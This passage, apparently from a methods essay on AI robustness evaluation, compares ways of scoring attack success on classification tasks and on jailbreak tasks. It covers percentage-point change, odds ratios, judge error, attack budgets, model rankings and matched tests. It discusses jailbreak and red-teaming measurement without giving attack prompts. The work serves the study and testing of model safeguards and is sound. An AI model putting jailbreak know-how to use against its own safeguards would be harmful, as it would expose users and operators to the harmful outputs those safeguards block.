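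When Howe and colleagues compared model sizes, they also used stronger attacks on some tasks than on others to keep success rates from bunching at 0 or 100 per cent. Their results can therefore show how robustness changes with model size within a task, but not which task is easier to attack.

Differences in chance level are harder to correct for. An attack that only scrambles the model's output can overturn about half of its correct answers on a two-label task. On harmful requests, the same model would produce nonsense, and a good judge would record almost no successes. The same attack would therefore seem strong on classification tasks and appear to fail on jailbreak tasks.

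### Trying out common scales

An invented example helps show whether a different scale could remove these problems. Under attack, wrong answers rise from 20 to 60 per cent on a balanced set of film reviews with two labels, and harmful answers rise from 2 to 20 per cent on a set of harmful requests. Each percentage is calculated over every item in the test.

| Scale | Film reviews, 20% → 60% | Harmful requests, 2% → 20% | Larger effect |
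|---|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | 40 | 18 | Reviews |
| Multiple of the starting rate | 3 | 10 | Requests |
| Share of correct behaviour removed | 50% | 18% | Reviews |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 12 | Requests |

The percentage-point change subtracts the failures from before the attack, so it is better than comparing 60 with 20. It is also easy to understand and stays stable when the starting rate is close to zero. But it doesn't account for how much worse each model could get, which was at most 80 points for the film-review model and 98 for the chat model. It also ignores chance, even though scrambling the labels would account for 30 of the 40 points on reviews.

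Dividing by the starting rate shows how many times more common failures become. This is a reasonable measure, but it is unstable when failures are rare. In the MLCommons results, unsafe replies about violent crimes became nearly 11 times as common, but the starting rate of 1.56 per cent was only 3 replies out of 192. Three more unsafe replies before the attack would have halved the multiple. The comparison also depends on which outcome is counted. Correct labels fell by half and refusals by less than a fifth, which reverses the order, as the third row of the table shows.

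The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For reviews, the odds of a wrong answer rise from $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ to $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, so the odds ratio is 6. The odds ratio has no upper limit, and it gives the same size of effect whether the evaluator counts failures or correct answers. Howe and colleagues use a log-odds axis to plot some of their success rates for different amounts of attack computation. This axis makes changes near 0 and 100 per cent easier to see.

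Small judge errors can badly distort an odds ratio. Suppose the measured success rates are 2 and 20 per cent, and the jailbreak judge accepts 90 per cent of real successes and 1 per cent of failures. The corrected rates are about 1.1 and 21.3 per cent, so the difference grows only from 18 to 20 points, but the odds ratio doubles from 12 to 24. If the judge accepted 2 per cent of failures, the corrected baseline would be zero and the odds ratio would be infinite.

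Odds ratios also depend on how much the items differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of failure by 10 on every item. If half the items start with a 1 per cent chance of failure and half with 50 per cent, the average rate rises from 25.5 to about 50 per cent, which is an odds ratio of only 2.9. If every item had started at 25.5 per cent, the odds ratio would have been 10. Two test sets could therefore give very different odds ratios even if the attack multiplied the odds by the same factor on every item in both.

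Plotting success rates against budget accounts for differences in the number of attempts. Suppose the attack on reviews succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the jailbreak 20 per cent with ten attempts per item, but 65 and 70 per cent with 100 attempts. Results at a single budget would not show that the attack on reviews has almost stopped improving while the jailbreak has overtaken it. The runs without an attack need the same budgets. Even then, an "attempt" may be one edit to a demonstration in the classification test and one complete reply in the jailbreak test. Counting calls to the model or total computation is fairer, but neither measures how much time or skill a real attacker would need.

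None of these scales accounts for harm. An operator could multiply each success rate by the expected number of attacks and the harm from each success to compare expected harm in one deployment. This comparison is legitimate, but the result would depend mainly on the assumed harm per success. Chouldechova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about types of harm within jailbreak tests. If two request sets reflect what users really ask, comparing their success rates shows which type of harm is more common in practice. Otherwise, one set may simply be easier than the other.

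### Whether rankings are enough

Someone choosing between two models may only want to know which is safer, and ranking them doesn't require exact attack success rates. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the expected measured rate rises with the true rate. The models will then be in the right order on average, even if both measured rates are wrong.

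But the errors have to be the same for both models. In the earlier example, system B ranks below system A although they are equally vulnerable, and in Fiedler's biology test the better model came last. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack with success rates of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, which reversed the ranking.

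Shared errors can also distort grades that depend on ratios. The MLCommons benchmark divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, partly to absorb errors that affect every model. Suppose the true rates are 4 per cent for a model and 2 per cent for the reference, and the judge has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent for both. The reported rates would be 13.2 and 11.6 per cent. The order is correct, but the model appears only 1.14 times as unsafe as the reference instead of twice as unsafe, and would be graded "Good" instead of "Fair".

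An evaluator can compare the two task families without a common scale by ranking several models by robustness in each family and checking whether the orders agree. This needs more than two models, since two orders of two models agree half the time by chance, and it needs several datasets, since rankings can change even between two sets of film reviews. In Howe and colleagues' tests, larger Qwen2.5 models resisted jailbreaks better, but size did not reliably help on classification. Only the models tested on jailbreaks had received safety training, so the difference may not be due to the task family.

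Ranking models within each column of results also cannot show whether an attack is worse for classifiers than for safety training, because that requires comparing the two columns.

### Comparisons that hold up

Some comparisons need no common scale, provided that the evaluator publishes the starting rates and checks the judge separately for each condition:

- **With and without tampering:** the same model, test items, settings and number of attempts show how much the attack adds.
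- **Two attacks on one model:** the rates are comparable if both attackers have the same goal, access and budget.
- **Two models under one attack:** the rates are comparable on the same items if the attacker puts equal effort into each model.
- **One attack in both families:** the evaluator can say whether it beats its controls in each family, but not in which family it is stronger.

A claim that a failure is possible needs even less evidence. One verified harmful answer proves that the model can give one, however often it does so on average. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, often aims only to find such examples.

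The matched test gives the closest comparison between classification and jailbreak tasks. The model labels harmful requests in one run and answers or refuses the same requests in another, and the evaluator records whether the attack changed the label, the reply, both or neither for each request. If many requests kept the correct label "harmful" but received a harmful answer, the attack weakened the model's refusals without stopping it from recognising harm. Because both runs use the same requests, the evaluator can make this comparison without deciding how many classification errors are equivalent to one jailbreak.
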